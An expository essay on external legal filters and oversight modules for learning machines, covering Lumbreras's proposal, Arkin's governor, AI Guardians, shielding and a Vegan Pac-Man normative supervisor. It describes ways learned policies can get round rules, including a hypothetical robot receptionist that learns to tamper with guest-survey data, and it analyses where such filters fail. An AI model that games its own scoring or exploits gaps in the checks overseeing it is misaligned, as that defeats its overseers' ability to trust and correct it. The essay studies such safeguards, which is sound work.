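# Filtered decision making: legal filters outside the decision process of learning and connected machines

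## What it means to filter a machine's actions

Filtered decision making is a proposal for making learning machines obey the law. These machines choose their own actions, and how they choose changes with experience. Under the proposal, a separate component that does not learn checks each action against a set of legal rules before the machine carries it out. If the action breaks a rule, the component blocks it and the machine does something safe instead. Lumbreras (2017) named the idea in *The Limits of Machine Ethics*, which appeared in a special issue of *Religions* on new technologies. Much of the paper concerns whether machines could ever have values of their own, and one section covers the engineering proposal.

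Suppose a delivery robot carries groceries from a shop to people's doors. It travels along pavements, crosses roads, rides in lifts, and gets faster at its rounds with experience. Suppose also that the town forbids such robots to cross on a red light, exceed walking pace on a pavement, or stop where they block a wheelchair ramp. The problem is how to make sure the robot follows these rules.

### From Asimov's laws to machine ethics

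The idea of binding robots by law comes from fiction. In the 1942 story "Runaround", Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws, in order of priority: do not injure people or let them come to harm, obey human orders, and protect your own existence. Any set of rules can produce situations in which following one means breaking another, and Asimov's ranking determines which rule to follow. Lumbreras points out that the ranking cannot resolve every conflict. If two people are in danger and the robot can reach only one of them, the conflict falls within a single law, so the robot needs further priorities or must choose at random.

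Research came much later. The journalist Mitchell Waldrop coined the term "machine ethics" in 1987, and researchers held a first symposium on the subject in 2005. The field studies how to make machines behave ethically. A related field, roboethics, deals with the issues that arise from how people use robots. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a "governor" to check the lethal actions of military robots, and Lumbreras based her filter on it. In 2011 two British research councils instead published principles for the people who design and use robots, because they held that humans, not robots, are the responsible agents.

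*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field of designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. This is distinct from regulating the companies that build the systems, though the two can support each other.

### The decision loop

Lumbreras defines an autonomous device as one that takes in sensory inputs, applies rules to them, and produces an action that can affect its surroundings. In a learning device, those rules change to serve a given goal better.

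The delivery robot's cameras show a red pedestrian light and an empty road. From these readings the robot forms a state, which is its picture of the situation. Its candidate actions in that state are to cross now, wait for green, drive on to the next crossing or turn back. It chooses one and carries it out, the situation changes, and the loop starts again.

A machine chooses its actions using a policy, which Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, defines in the standard way as a function π from states to actions. In reinforcement learning, a system is trained by trial and error. Each action brings a numerical reward, and the system looks for the policy that collects the most reward in the long run. One common method estimates a value Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. This value is the total reward expected from taking a in s and then following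 the best policy, with later rewards usually counting for less.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses one for each minute it takes. Crossing now, on red, gets it to the door in four minutes, using the next crossing takes five, and waiting for green takes six. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the three options are worth 6, 5 and 4 points. The robot crosses on red because that option scores highest and the colour of the light does not affect the score.

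A rule can enter this loop at four places. The first is the design, where engineers can fit a motor that cannot exceed walking pace, so the robot cannot speed. The second is the training, where a 20-point penalty for crossing on red lowers the value of doing so from 6 to −14. The third is the policy's own reasoning, where the machine considers the rule while choosing an action. The fourth is between choice and action, where something outside the policy can stop the robot after the policy picks "cross now".

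The same places exist in systems built on language models, under other names. Kolt and colleagues list a model's training texts, the later training that shapes its behavior, the standing instructions it receives at run time, filters on its inputs and outputs, and controls on the tools it may use. Any of them could incorporate a statute.

### Filter, norm, permitted set, fallback action

A filter sits outside the policy and permits or blocks candidate actions according to norms, which are rules that state what is forbidden, required or permitted. Logicians treat the three as interchangeable up to a point, because forbidding an action means requiring that it not happen, and permitting it means not forbidding it.

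A filter can handle duties as well as bans. If a police officer orders a robot to stop, the duty to stop rules out every other candidate action, since the robot can do only one thing at a time. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) treats obligations this way.

Some norms classify things and actions. Alcaraz describes them with the formula "A counts as B in context Y". For example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as theft, unless the person leaving is the manager. The robot's filter needs such norms before it can apply any others. If the robot's cameras detect a sloping strip of concrete, the filter cannot apply the ban on blocking ramps until that strip counts as a ramp.

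The candidate actions that pass the filter form the permitted set. At the red light, the filter removes "cross now" and leaves the other three. What the robot does next depends on the design. In Lumbreras's version, the policy sends a single choice to the filter. If the filter rejects it, the robot takes the fallback action, a default that the rule-writing committee chose as the safest. For the robot at the kerb, this might be standing still, which is worth 4 points if the robot then crosses on green. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* instead describes an external module, the normative supervisor, that removes the unlawful options and leaves a set of compliant ones. A robot that can choose from that set drives on to the next crossing, which is worth 5 points.

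The fallback still needs thought under either arrangement, because standing still, for example, is safe at the kerb but dangerous in the middle of the road. In some situations, every available action also breaks some norm, so the permitted set is empty.

### Why learning and connection make trouble

If a machine does not learn and works in simple surroundings, engineers can often establish whether it will comply with the law before they switch it on. According to Lumbreras, learning makes this harder in two ways. A learning device can surprise even its programmer, so it is hard to establish that it will always comply. Its strategy may also be unreadable, so that even someone who inspects it cannot tell whether it complies. She gives the example of an insurance algorithm that never receives a customer's race or sex but can build proxies for them from other data, because the proxies make its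 predictions more accurate. Its quotes may then break anti-discrimination law, even though no line of code reveals the discrimination.

Penalties during training help, but as Alcaraz observes, they don't guarantee exactly what the system has learnt. The robot's behaviour depends on the size of the penalty, and at 20 points it drives on to the next crossing. If the penalty is only one point, crossing on red is worth the same as driving to the next crossing, so the scoring doesn't favour the lawful route.

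*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) argues that systems that reason with explicit rules are easier to verify, because computer scientists have long experience in proving things about such programs. For purely learned behaviour, formal proof may be out of reach at present, so developers have to rely on testing instead. But ten thousand test crossings are evidence only about similar crossings, and if the robot keeps learning after its release, those tests were run on a policy it no longer has.

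Connection adds to this, because part of what the robot does now depends on devices that its makers did not build. It calls a lift, receives the timing of the traffic lights from the city, and shares its map with the rest of the fleet. A shortcut that one robot discovers can reach all the others overnight. Some harms also arise only from the combined actions of several machines. If a dozen robots each wait lawfully outside the same block of flats, together they close off the pavement. Kolt and colleagues give the more serious examples of pricing systems that collude and trading systems that together bring down a market.

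Connection also makes the 2017 proposal possible, because Lumbreras wants the filter online, where one correction reaches every device of a class at once.

### Two distinctions

Lumbreras divides machine ethics into negative and positive. Negative ethics aims to prevent harm to others, generally through a code of actions to avoid, such as killing, stealing or lying. "Do not block the ramp" is a rule of this kind. Positive ethics aims at the largest good and usually judges a decision by its consequences, as in the instruction "Get the most groceries to the most people."

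She also distinguishes top-down from bottom-up ethics. As she uses the terms, an agent in top-down ethics accepts moral rules, or a definition of the good, as objective. Kant's ethics is her example. In bottom-up ethics, the agent selects its own values and refines them through experience.

Most of the field uses "bottom-up" more loosely than Lumbreras does. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, applies it to machines that learn how to act from enough correctly labelled data, and Alcaraz includes learning by trial and error. The delivery robot is bottom-up in this looser sense because it works out for itself how to deliver quickly. It does not meet Lumbreras's standard, because its engineers set the goal by awarding points for quick delivery.

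The two distinctions give four combinations. The robot's pursuit of points is top-down and positive, and a legal filter is top-down and negative. A bottom-up negative machine would learn from its own experience what counts as harm, and a bottom-up positive one would discover what goodness is. Lumbreras holds that no machine built on current technology can do either. She recommends combining a purpose set by the programmer, which the machine learns to pursue, with a filter on its actions. She considers obeying the law a necessary step in machine ethics, but not all of it.

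### Where a filter fits among the ways to secure compliance

Also in 2017, Henry Prakken, who works on computer models of legal reasoning, approached the problem from the legal side in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*. Most software in his field helps people decide legal questions, often about past events. A self-driving car, however, has to judge its own next move while driving, and in many cases no human can check the decision. Prakken distinguishes three ways to make such a car conform to the law.

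Regimentation means designing a system so that it cannot behave in the unwanted way. A motor that cannot exceed walking pace is a simple example. For more complicated machines, engineers can check the system's behaviour against a formal model of correct behaviour before release, but the machine never reasons with that model. The method works less well as machines become more autonomous and their surroundings more complex, because nobody can fully predict what the machines will encounter or do.

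Reasoning means enabling the system to work out whether its own behaviour is lawful, which requires an explicit representation of the law inside it. Training means letting the system learn lawful behaviour from many cases. Training does not aim for a full guarantee and relies on tests for validation.

Prakken's list does not include external filters, and they do not fit neatly into any of its three categories. Like the reasoning approach, an external filter applies explicit legal rules at run time, but the policy that chooses the actions need not contain those rules. Like regimentation, it aims at a guarantee, but it checks one action at a time on the street, whereas regimentation checks the whole system in advance. It can also be added to a trained policy. It is perhaps best described as a component that engineers regiment because they cannot regiment the policy. The guarantee is therefore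 limited by the filter's rules and the facts it receives. If the filter mistakes a police officer for an ordinary pedestrian, it will apply the wrong norm even without malfunctioning.

A filter is more deeply mismatched with Prakken's view that autonomous systems should be "rule-guided" and not "rule-governed", in which the law is one factor among several and social convention or common sense sometimes overrides it. He mentions drivers who go slightly over the speed limit because the whole queue does. Suppose a van is blocking the pavement and a robot could get past by using two metres of empty road, where it has no right to be. Most people would go round the van, but a filter without an exception for this situation would keep the robot where it is.

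### Three positions and three questions

Lumbreras's position is that the law should stand outside the policy, in a filter that the learning process cannot alter.

Others would put the legal check inside the decision process. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to design AI agents that reject illegal actions themselves, even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. The proposal draws on the law of agency, which assumes that a human agent keeps an independent duty to obey the law whatever the employer wants.

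The remaining position is that law cannot be applied as a filter, or can be only in a few well-defined areas. Legal terms such as "reasonable" have no settled application to new cases, rules conflict, and some cases require exceptions that no drafter foresaw. Prakken's study of Dutch traffic law supplies much of the material for this view, although he considers most traffic rules fairly precise. Kolt and colleagues concede that law is often indeterminate and contested, but reply that any instruction in ordinary language has the same problem, and that courts at least have methods for dealing with it.

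These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether a fixed filter still works however the policy changes as the system learns, or whether the policy comes to produce the same unlawful result through actions that look lawful. The second is what happens when devices are connected and the harm comes from a dozen actions that each passed the check. The third is who is liable when a filter fails. If the robot crosses on red with the filter's approval and a cyclist falls, the claim could be against the shop that runs the robot, the company that trained the policy, or the committee that wrote the rules.

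## The case for a legal filter outside the decision process

In *The Limits of Machine Ethics*, Sara Lumbreras argues that a machine's code of conduct should come from law, forbid actions while leaving goals to the programmer, and be kept where the machine's learning cannot change it. She also offers a theory of values and language, which she presents as the outer limit of machine ethics. Her arguments vary considerably in strength, and the case for the filter depends less on this theory than one might expect.

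### Why law, and why prohibitions

Lumbreras first distinguishes rules by their source. Some express a moral duty, as Kant's categorical imperative does. Others reflect a social contract, either explicitly, like statutes, or implicitly, like customs. She holds that moral duties are very hard to turn into a check that simply approves or dismisses an action, while the rules of a social contract are easier to state objectively. That is nearly her whole argument for law, and it doesn't fully support her conclusion. Her distinction groups customs with statutes, but nobody has written most customs down, and a traffic code is usable because somebody drafted and published it.

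A moral code can also serve as a check on behaviour. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) sets out a design for a learning agent that infers moral obligations from a theory of reasons and keeps its behaviour in line with them. However, there is no agreement on who should set the moral reasons.

Lumbreras argues that obeying the law is a more ambitious standard than it may seem, because in many fields a machine that did only that would behave better than people commonly do. Her example is war, where conditions make the rules hard to respect. She does not call law sufficient, a view she attributes to Bryan Casey. In *Amoral Machines*, Casey (2017) argues that profit-maximising firms will design their machines around the legal liability they predict and worry much less about right and wrong. That may well be true of firms, but it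 doesn't show that the law covers everything a machine ought to avoid.

Lumbreras's argument for prohibitions is mostly an argument against relying on goals alone. A machine that aims to do the most good has to calculate the consequences of its actions, which soon become unmanageable even in simple circumstances. It also needs a definition of "good" that it can compute. Lumbreras imagines a robot hotel receptionist scored by guest surveys. The robot tries different ways of treating guests and keeps the ones that please them most, but it could also learn to tamper with the survey data. A ban on tampering would prevent this without anyone having to define hospitality.

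This is her best example, and it also shows the limits of the protection. The filter is supposed to stop any unacceptable action before it happens. But she concedes that probably nobody would have anticipated the tampering, so the ban enters the code only after some robot has already done it. The filter therefore prevents only repeats of the tampering, which is still very useful if ten thousand robot receptionists share one code.

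The difficulty of calculating consequences also affects some prohibitions. The delivery robot's filter can apply "do not cross on red" by detecting the colour of the light, but to apply "do not injure anyone" it has to predict the results of the robot's actions. Lumbreras lists establishing the consequences of actions in complex or uncertain settings as one of the two main risks in building a filter, along with defining the rules objectively. Prohibitions are therefore easier to apply than goals when they describe an act, but much less so when they describe a result, and legal codes contain many of both kinds.

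### Why outside the policy

A machine that learns can find a way around a rule if doing so helps it achieve its goal. Lumbreras therefore proposes that a separate module, the filter, approve each decision before the machine can act on it. When the filter blocks a decision, it also alerts the programmer.

The legal filter suits learning devices because it checks only the action, not the reasoning behind it. Nobody has to understand the policy, or rewrite the rules just because the policy has changed. Lumbreras supports this part with an argument that is sound within its limits.

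She also wants the module to be independent of the machine's users and programmers. Arkin's governor for military robots lets an operator override the ethical control if the operator is certain enough. But in her design, a person could overrule the machine's choice only before the legal check, so the person's order would have to pass it too.

This part of the paper also makes claims without supporting them. Lumbreras says that a module that cannot learn is sure to function correctly in the future. A fixed module will keep applying the same rules, but the policy may by then have learned to do things the rules don't cover. She accepts this when she asks for regular updates to the codes, which require people to work out what the new rules should be.

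She also says the filter "ensures" compliance, but *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) gives a reason to doubt this. Filtering actions by duty assumes perfect knowledge of the current state of the world, and even that knowledge might not be enough, because the verdict on an action can depend on how things actually turn out.

The filter is poorly suited to her insurance example. Suppose the algorithm quotes a customer £600. The filter receives the price and perhaps a customer profile that omits race, and a £600 quote is not unlawful in itself. The discrimination is in the pattern across thousands of quotes. For this case, Lumbreras would favour learning methods that people can read, such as small decision trees, and as a last resort she would feed test profiles to the algorithm and compare the results. These are sensible ideas, but they examine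 the algorithm's overall policy, so the filter is not enough on its own here.

Lumbreras's claims about connected devices are less developed. She would sort learning machines by function, such as trading, war and caregiving, and enact a set of rules for each class, so that a single online update could replace reprogramming each machine. This is a good argument from convenience. The design also implies that one code could bind machines from different makers, since the module doesn't belong to any programmer. But she never discusses makers, so she doesn't explain why competing companies would accept a shared module or who would run it.

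She describes the devices as "interconnected", but her design connects each device only to the module, so she has no argument about machines that affect one another. Requiring this connection also has a drawback, because a device that loses it must immediately pause all its actions. A caregiving robot that lost its Wi-Fi while lifting a patient out of the bath would stop mid-lift.

### Machines, values and language

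In the rest of the paper, Lumbreras explains why she thinks machines cannot develop values of their own. She borrows Javier Leach's distinction between public languages, which all users understand in the same way, and personal languages, which add subjective experience. Mathematics and program code are public, while words for emotions and values, such as "disgust" and "justice", are personal. Words differ in how subjective they are. She regards "chair" as less subjective than "non-combatant", and "fairness" as arguably the most subjective value.

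In this argument, a machine's purpose is the function that its learning algorithm optimises. Somebody has to write that function in code, which is a public language, so the purpose can contain only what a public language can express. A programmer can translate a personal concept into public terms, but some of its meaning is lost. A table of wavelengths captures colour fairly well. For a self-driving car, "avoiding harm" might become "avoiding collision with another car or a human being". Fairness might become equal portions, which a robot that serves food can check by weighing the trays, without understanding justice. The machine can evolve strategies for optimising such a function but not the value behind it, because holding a value requires subjectivity, and Lumbreras sees no sign that current technology produces any.

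The weakest step in the argument is the one that requires the programmer to state the value. Kolt and colleagues describe how developers train current systems with feedback from people and other AI systems, guided by specifications written in ordinary language. Some systems also retrieve these specifications and reason about them before answering. A specification can include a principle like "uphold fairness" and explain it with a few short scenarios, even though nobody has reduced fairness to a formula.

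Lumbreras anticipates part of this. She discusses a machine that learns from an outside judge's ratings of fairness, and says that it learns a function that fits the ratings, while the concept of fairness still comes from outside. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up part of her original claim. The judge can use "fair" in its full personal sense without being able to define it. Only the ratings have to be public, and any input to a computer is public in that sense. Her claim that happiness and justice cannot define a machine's purpose is therefore hard to maintain as a claim about engineering. Better training methods don't refute her separate claim that the machine doesn't understand them.

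The step about subjectivity depends on who bears the burden of proof. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has written that adding a value module to a pattern-recognising brain could create a complete mind, and Lumbreras objects that he doesn't explain how anyone would build the module. She's right, but the missing explanation doesn't make the module impossible, and she limits her conclusion to present technology. She also considers evolutionary game theory, in which cooperation can emerge because it helps individuals or groups survive. She argues that survival guides this behaviour, not moral values. That makes cooperation alone poor evidence of values, though such a process might still produce creatures who hold them, since humans evolved too.

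The case for filters doesn't seem to depend on this theory. Even if the theory is wrong and the delivery robot comes to care about justice, it might still break the law, as people who care about justice sometimes do. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni observe in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that even people with a highly developed sense of right and wrong sometimes misbehave, and that society often responds by setting new limits on them. The receptionist example doesn't depend on the theory either. It assumes only that the survey score is an imperfect measure of what the hotel wants, which is easy to accept.

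If anything, the theory weakens the case for the filter. Lumbreras prefers law because it is objective, but "non-combatant", her example of a partly subjective word, is the kind of term that a filter on a weapon would have to apply. If a programmer's goal loses something when it is translated into code, so does a committee's rule. On her theory, the filter should work best for rules about speeds and traffic lights.

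### Separate programs to oversee the others

The strongest independent support for separation comes from *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016), which was published a year before her paper and uses no theory of language. It divides AI into operational programs, which guide machines, and oversight programs, called "AI Guardians", which keep the operational programs within the law.

Etzioni and Etzioni's main example is a self-driving car that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. It may learn from other cars to break the speed limit. A regulator therefore cannot certify the car after one test and assume that its guidance system will stay the same. Human inspectors cannot follow the changes either, because the programs are too opaque and make too many decisions. The Etzionis therefore want a monitor program in the car that constantly checks its speed and its distance from other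 cars.

The monitor is the guardian closest to Lumbreras's filter, and many of the others would work after the machine has acted. In one hypothetical case, a bank forbids its loan program to use race or any stand-in for race, such as a zip code. Three years later, African American applicants show a court that the program rejected them although their credit scores were at least as good as those of successful white applicants. The court needs to know whether someone built the bias in or the program learned it. Etzioni and Etzioni would give this job to an "interrogator" program. It would examine the kind of pattern that a check on single actions misses. But they say that the loan program keeps no record of the steps behind its decisions, and they don't explain how the interrogator would reconstruct them.

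In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, a companion article in Communications of the ACM, the Etzionis compare a guardian to a household circuit breaker, which is quite reliable though far less sophisticated than the electrical system it protects. This is probably the best argument for a simple filter. The argument works for the speed limit because speed, like current, is a single quantity that a device can measure, but it works much less well for discriminatory lending. Elsewhere, Etzioni and Etzioni say that guardians will have to become smarter as the programs they oversee improve. Circuit breakers don't work this way, and Lumbreras doesn't want her module to.

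The two proposals also differ in how strict they are. The Etzionis don't want rigid controls, because operational systems need latitude to learn. They would let a passenger exceed the speed limit to rush to a hospital, but a program could pull the car over if the passenger then drove dangerously. Under Lumbreras's design, the car would keep to the limit unless the rules already contained an exception.

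The Etzionis came closer to her position on weapons. *Reining in Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021) summarises their proposal for guardians that would prevent a weapon from targeting schools or relying on a single source of information.

More recent writers support parts of the case. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues start from the fact that people use computers to break the law, and expect AI agents to become increasingly capable of doing the same. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan write that before governments entrust AI agents with power, it is essential to verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed otherwise.

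*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest reasons for preventing unlawful acts rather than relying on penalties afterwards. Lawsuits and prosecutions restrain governments only weakly, because officials may have legal immunity, the state may pay their damages, and they may be pardoned for crimes. A human official still has a conscience and a fear of prison, but an AI agent designed only to carry out its principal's intentions would, by default, lack many of these incentives. Because this argument concerns when to intervene, it equally supports an external filter and a law-abiding policy, although the workshop's organisers want the agent itself to refuse.

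Separate checks with legal content are already in use. Kolt and colleagues mention Llama Guard, a Meta program that screens what language models produce. Its hazard categories draw on legal ones, such as violent crime, defamation and intellectual property. But Llama Guard is a trained classifier, so it differs from the fixed rulebook that Lumbreras has in mind.

### A legal code or a moral code

A filter could enforce moral rules as well as legal ones, so choosing legal rules needs its own defence. Etzioni and Etzioni prefer legal rules because legislatures and courts decide which values the law enforces, whereas "there is no Supreme Court for ethics".

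Without a legal filter, somebody has to pick a moral theory, and every theory sometimes gives answers that many people find unacceptable. Etzioni and Etzioni mention the old objection that an absolute ban on lying would oblige you to tell a murderer where his victim is. A car that minimised total damage might choose to crash into the cheaper of two cars. Copying the public doesn't help much, because a machine would learn whatever is common, including speeding and tailgating. The Etzionis also cite an experiment by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. Most participants wanted driverless cars to sacrifice a passenger to save a greater number of pedestrians, but wanted their own car to put its passengers first.

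O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law because it is legitimate through democratic enactment, comes from a small set of recognised sources, usually has clearer prohibitions than morality does, and has procedures for settling disputes about its meaning. These are good reasons, but a filter has only part of each advantage.

The filter raises a question of legitimacy, because a parliament passes a statute in words and somebody then has to turn those words into code. Lumbreras gives this work to a committee but doesn't say who appoints it. The committee would have to decide whether to follow a rule's literal wording or its purpose, and its choice would bind every device in the class. Kolt and colleagues also tie the legitimacy of law to democratic societies under the rule of law. In a dictatorship, the same module would enforce the dictator's decrees equally well.

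The law's precision, too, helps a filter most where people have already argued about a term many times. Kolt and colleagues point out that courts test legal rules in real disputes, so the law becomes more complete as precedents accumulate. Developers' specifications are getting longer, but they have traditionally contained few concrete applications. A filter can use the answers courts have already given, but it cannot wait for a new one, because a court may take months and the robot at the kerb has a second or two.

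Legislators also don't necessarily expect full enforcement. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, many people resent unfailing enforcement even of rules they support, such as speed limits, and there are probably many laws that AI agents should not obey perfectly. A moral code leaves more room for this kind of judgement than a filter with no override, which can be lenient only if the drafters write the leniency into its rules.

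The law also leaves some choices open. In Etzioni and Etzioni's example, a car must stop at a stop sign but may or may not stop for a hitchhiker. They would leave the second choice to the owner, with help from an "ethics bot", a program that infers the owner's moral preferences from past behaviour. If the owner buys recycled paper and gives to an environmental charity, the bot might tell the car to use cleaner fuel. They aren't worried about harmful preferences because, they argue, society leaves to individuals only the choices it considers not significantly harmful. This view is too complacent about new technology, since a legislature may have left a choice open only because nobody had thought of it. The Etzionis themselves note that inventions from guns to drones have required new laws.

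Legal and moral codes both vary from place to place. *A/IS culture and context*, a guide to designing autonomous systems, says that designers need to be mindful of ethical differences between cultures, and that laws are easy to identify because governments document them publicly. Law also has rules for deciding which country's law applies, and morality has no real equivalent. The applicable law is obvious for a robot that delivers groceries in one town, but not for a trading program with a developer in California, a server in Ireland and a customer in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues write that the choice could depend on the location of the system, its servers, its developer, its user or the people it affects, and they suggest using location data and regularly updated databases of local law. Lumbreras sorts her codes by the function of the device and doesn't mention countries. An international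 version of her module would need a code for each class of device in each jurisdiction, and would have to determine which one applied before checking anything.

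## How a filter checks an action, step by step

Once a filter has the right code for the place and the device, it uses a description of the situation to check whether each action is lawful. The basic operation takes two lines of mathematics. Most of the difficulty lies in its assumptions that the sensors are right, that somebody has connected words like "block" to things a sensor can detect, and that a lawful action exists.

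### The permitted set

Let A(s) be the set of actions that the machine could take in state s. The permitted set C(s) contains the ones that break no norm:

C(s) = { a ∈ A(s) : no norm forbids a in s }

The filtered choice is the permitted action with the highest value:

a* = argmax Q(s, a), over all a ∈ C(s)

"Argmax" picks the action with the largest value, not the value itself. For the delivery robot at the red light, a* is driving on to the next crossing, which is worth 5 points.

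Under this definition, an action that no norm mentions stays in C(s) and is therefore permitted, however strange it is. For example, the filter would let a robot take a short cut through a fountain unless a norm covered that action.

The values Q(s, a) can also be wrong once a filter is added, because a policy trained without one learned them assuming it could take any action at every later step. Suppose the robot rates the next crossing at 5 points because it expects to cross there at once, whatever the light. If that light is also red, the filter will stop the robot again, and waiting at the first crossing might have been better. So a* is the best lawful next step only according to estimates that ignore the filter.

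### Filtering before the choice and after it

To apply the formula directly, the machine has to run the filter first and give the policy C(s) as a menu. The alternative is a veto on the policy's single choice, π(s):

output = π(s) if π(s) ∈ C(s); otherwise the fallback action f(s)

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues call the two arrangements preemptive and post-posed shielding. Their shield is a filter that engineers compute in advance from a safety rule and a rough model of the machine's surroundings.

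A veto is easier to add than a filter that acts before the choice, because it checks one action instead of all of them and works on a finished policy that nobody can retrain. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the learner needs no information about the shield. Filtering before the choice requires a policy that can choose from a changing set of actions.

The veto can lead to a worse next action, since the robot waits for 4 points when it could have driven on for 5. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this loss by having the policy submit a ranked list. The shield takes the first safe action on the list and picks its own only if none is safe. If the robot ranks all four actions by value, the result is a*. The two arrangements therefore differ mainly in how much of the policy's ranking reaches the filter. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) also connects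 the two arrangements by building a veto from a preemptive shield. The veto returns an action from the preemptive shield's safe set, preferably the policy's own choice if the set contains it.

It also matters whether the shield is used during training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) notes that a policy trained without the shield may have learned a strategy that contradicts it, which makes each intervention more harmful to performance.

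The veto formula doesn't guarantee that the fallback action, f(s), is lawful. In Lumbreras's design, a committee fixes the fallback in advance, so it can't be adapted to the particular state. A post-posed shield is clearly better because it chooses a replacement from the actions that are safe in the current state.

### One rule with numbers

Article 19 of the Dutch traffic regulations requires drivers to always be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. Prakken thought the self-driving technology of 2017 could comply with this rule. It is a good first rule for a filter because it can be checked with arithmetic.

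Suppose a car is travelling at v metres per second. It covers vt metres in the t seconds before the brakes take hold. It then slows at a constant rate b, which takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/(2b) metres. If d is the clear distance, the filter permits the speed v when

vt + v²/(2b) ≤ d

Take t = 0.5 s and b = 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. At 25 m/s, or 90 km/h, the car needs 12.5 metres to react and 52.1 metres to brake, which makes 64.6 metres. If the car's sensors show 50 metres of clear road, the filter blocks that speed. To find the highest speed it would permit, solve the equation for v:

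v = −bt + √(b²t² + 2bd) = −3 + √609 ≈ 21.7 m/s

The permitted set here is a range of speeds, so a filter that runs before the choice doesn't need to test each speed. It can give the policy a maximum speed of 21.7 m/s, or about 78 km/h. A veto would reject 25 m/s and need a fallback, and the sensible one is to slow to 21.7 m/s. An emergency stop would also satisfy Article 19, but on a busy road it could cause the kind of collision the rule is meant to prevent.

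Even with exact arithmetic, the filter can approve an unsafe speed if its inputs are wrong. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 18.1 m/s. A filter that still assumes 6 m/s² will approve 21.7 m/s, and from that speed the car needs nearly 70 metres to stop, 20 more than it has. The distance d can also be wrong. If the sensors miss a pedestrian in dark clothes 40 metres away, the filter applies the rule correctly but with too large a value of d. Engineers can build in a margin by assuming weaker brakes and a shorter sensor range, but the car is then slower even when the margin isn't needed.

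The half-second also has to include the time the filter takes to check the action. A machine moving at 25 m/s travels 2.5 metres during a check that takes a tenth of a second.

### Arkin's governor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, the design that Lumbreras adapted, sits between the part of a military robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. Arkin expresses the laws of war and a mission's rules of engagement as prohibitions, which rule out an attack (for instance, because of where the target is), and obligations, which require an attack on a particular kind of target. The governor blocks an attack by default and allows lethal force only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it.

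For lethal force, then, an action is forbidden unless a rule permits it. If the drafters forgot a case, the robot does not fire, whereas the definition of C(s) would have allowed it to. This seems right for weapons, but a delivery robot that needed explicit permission for every movement could not do its job.

If an attack passes, the governor checks it for proportionality, the legal requirement that harm to civilians not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. It estimates the damage from different combinations of weapon, aim and release position, and searches for one whose damage is acceptable given the target's military importance. It can therefore alter a proposed attack as well as approve or reject it. If no combination is acceptable, the robot does not fire.

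Arkin's design prevents the robot from using lethal force outside its constraints, provided that the constraints are complete and the evidence is correct. The governor receives as inputs whether the people in view are combatants, how important the target is, and how far the blast will reach. If the robot mistakes a wedding party for a platoon, it will carry out the whole procedure correctly, but on the wrong facts.

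### The normative supervisor

Traffic law has many exceptions, and Arkin's constraints do not by themselves supply a general method for reasoning with them. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a filter around a logic designed for such reasoning. They described the filter more fully in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022). It runs before the machine chooses an action, and at each step the machine sends it the current state and the possible actions.

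The supervisor translates the state into facts and the norms into rules. Strict rules hold without exception, while defeasible rules hold unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides them. A third type, the defeater, can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. The researchers use defeaters to express explicit permissions. A ranking settles conflicts between rules.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gives an example from traffic. A car must not proceed on red, but it may turn right on red if that is safe. Under two further norms, turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. Suppose the car is about to turn right on red and a cyclist is 80 centimetres from its path. The turn is unsafe, so the permission doesn't apply and the filter removes the turn. If the cyclist is three metres away and nothing else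 makes the turn unsafe, the permission overrides the ban and the filter keeps the turn as an option.

A theorem prover called SPINdle does the reasoning. To conclude that an action is forbidden, it must first find a rule that applies and supports the ban. It must then show that each opposing rule either doesn't apply or is overridden by a stronger one. The researchers tried this on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a character moves through a maze eating pellets while two ghosts wander. After Pac-Man eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers forbade eating ghosts and called the result Vegan Pac-Man.

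Pac-Man can only choose a direction, but the ban on eating ghosts doesn't mention directions, so the supervisor has to derive at each step which directions the ban rules out. Suppose Pac-Man is in square (2,3) and a scared ghost is in (2,5). Moving north would take him to (2,4), next to the ghost, so the supervisor derives that the ghost is in range to the north. Moving north towards a scared ghost in range counts as eating it, so the ban forbids him to move north. The ghost moves at random and might move away, but Neufeld and colleagues chose to treat any move that could reasonably lead to a violation as a violation.

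They prove that the procedure returns either an empty set or a set of actions that all comply with the norms. This guarantee covers only the norms as written and the facts as supplied. In one of their games, the supervisor reasoned correctly, but Pac-Man still ate a ghost. The two had moved into a power pellet's square at the same moment. The ghost wasn't scared when the supervisor checked the move, so no rule forbade it. The pellet then scared the ghost, which let Pac-Man eat it.

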